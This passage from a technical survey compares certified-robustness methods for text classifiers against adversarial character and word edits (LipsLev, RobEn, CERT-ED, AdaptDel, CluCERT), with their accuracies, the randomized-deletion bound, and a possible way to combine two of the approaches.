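On AG-News, which has four classes, the LipsLev classifier had a standard accuracy of 74.80% and a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 25% for any number of edits, so the certificate for two edits is still too weak to be useful there.

These figures are not directly comparable with RobEn's 80.7% on SST-2 because the datasets and numbers of classes differ, and LipsLev uses a small convolutional network instead of BERT. LipsLev also reports a lower bound. The classifier's robust accuracy against one edit on AG-News was 62.07%. On SST-2, LipsLev's best results were 18.69% for one edit and 1.83% for two, but the two methods assume different attackers. LipsLev allows edits anywhere, while RobEn allows many more edits of a narrower kind.

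Longer texts tend to have more encodings under RobEn, but LipsLev certifies them more often than shorter ones, probably because one character matters less in a longer text. On SST-2, the sentences LipsLev certified against one edit averaged 127 characters, and the others averaged 98.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, count whole words, where a word is anything between two spaces. One edit can insert a word, delete one or replace it with any other string, however many characters differ. Their method is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes most of the words in each version of the text. An edited word affects only the votes in which it remains. If each word has a probability p of deletion, the answer is safe against r edits when the winning class leads the runner-up by at least

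2(1 − p^r)

With p = 0.8, the required lead is 40 percentage points for one edit, 72 for two and 97.6 for three. Four edits would require a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible. Deleting more words extends the guarantee but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with.

CERT-ED had a standard accuracy of 93.33% on AG-News, and its median guarantee covered two edited words. On a set of emails, with 90% of the words deleted, the median was six, the maximum possible at that deletion rate. The underlying classifier was RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, so CERT-ED is not limited to small networks, as LipsLev is. Like CluCERT's, its guarantee is statistical, with a confidence level of 95%.

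*AdaptDel* (2025) improves on this by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can better tolerate the loss. This raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, with little or no loss of standard accuracy. By contrast, Wang and colleagues define CluCERT's certificate by comparing texts word by word at the same positions, so it covers replaced words but not inserted or deleted ones.

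Even a small number of edits can change a text's correct label. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Inserting one word turns "the movie was miserable" into "the movie was not miserable", so a certificate that covers any single-word edit guarantees that the classifier gives both sentences the same label.

A developer could in principle combine the two approaches by encoding a text with RobEn and then applying random deletion to the cluster tokens. Allowed typos in stable words would leave the tokens unchanged, so they would not count as edits. Only other changes, such as a new first letter, a symbol or an inserted word, and typos in unstable words would count toward the certified number of edits. The combined guarantee would again be statistical, and the classifier would have to handle both merged and missing words.
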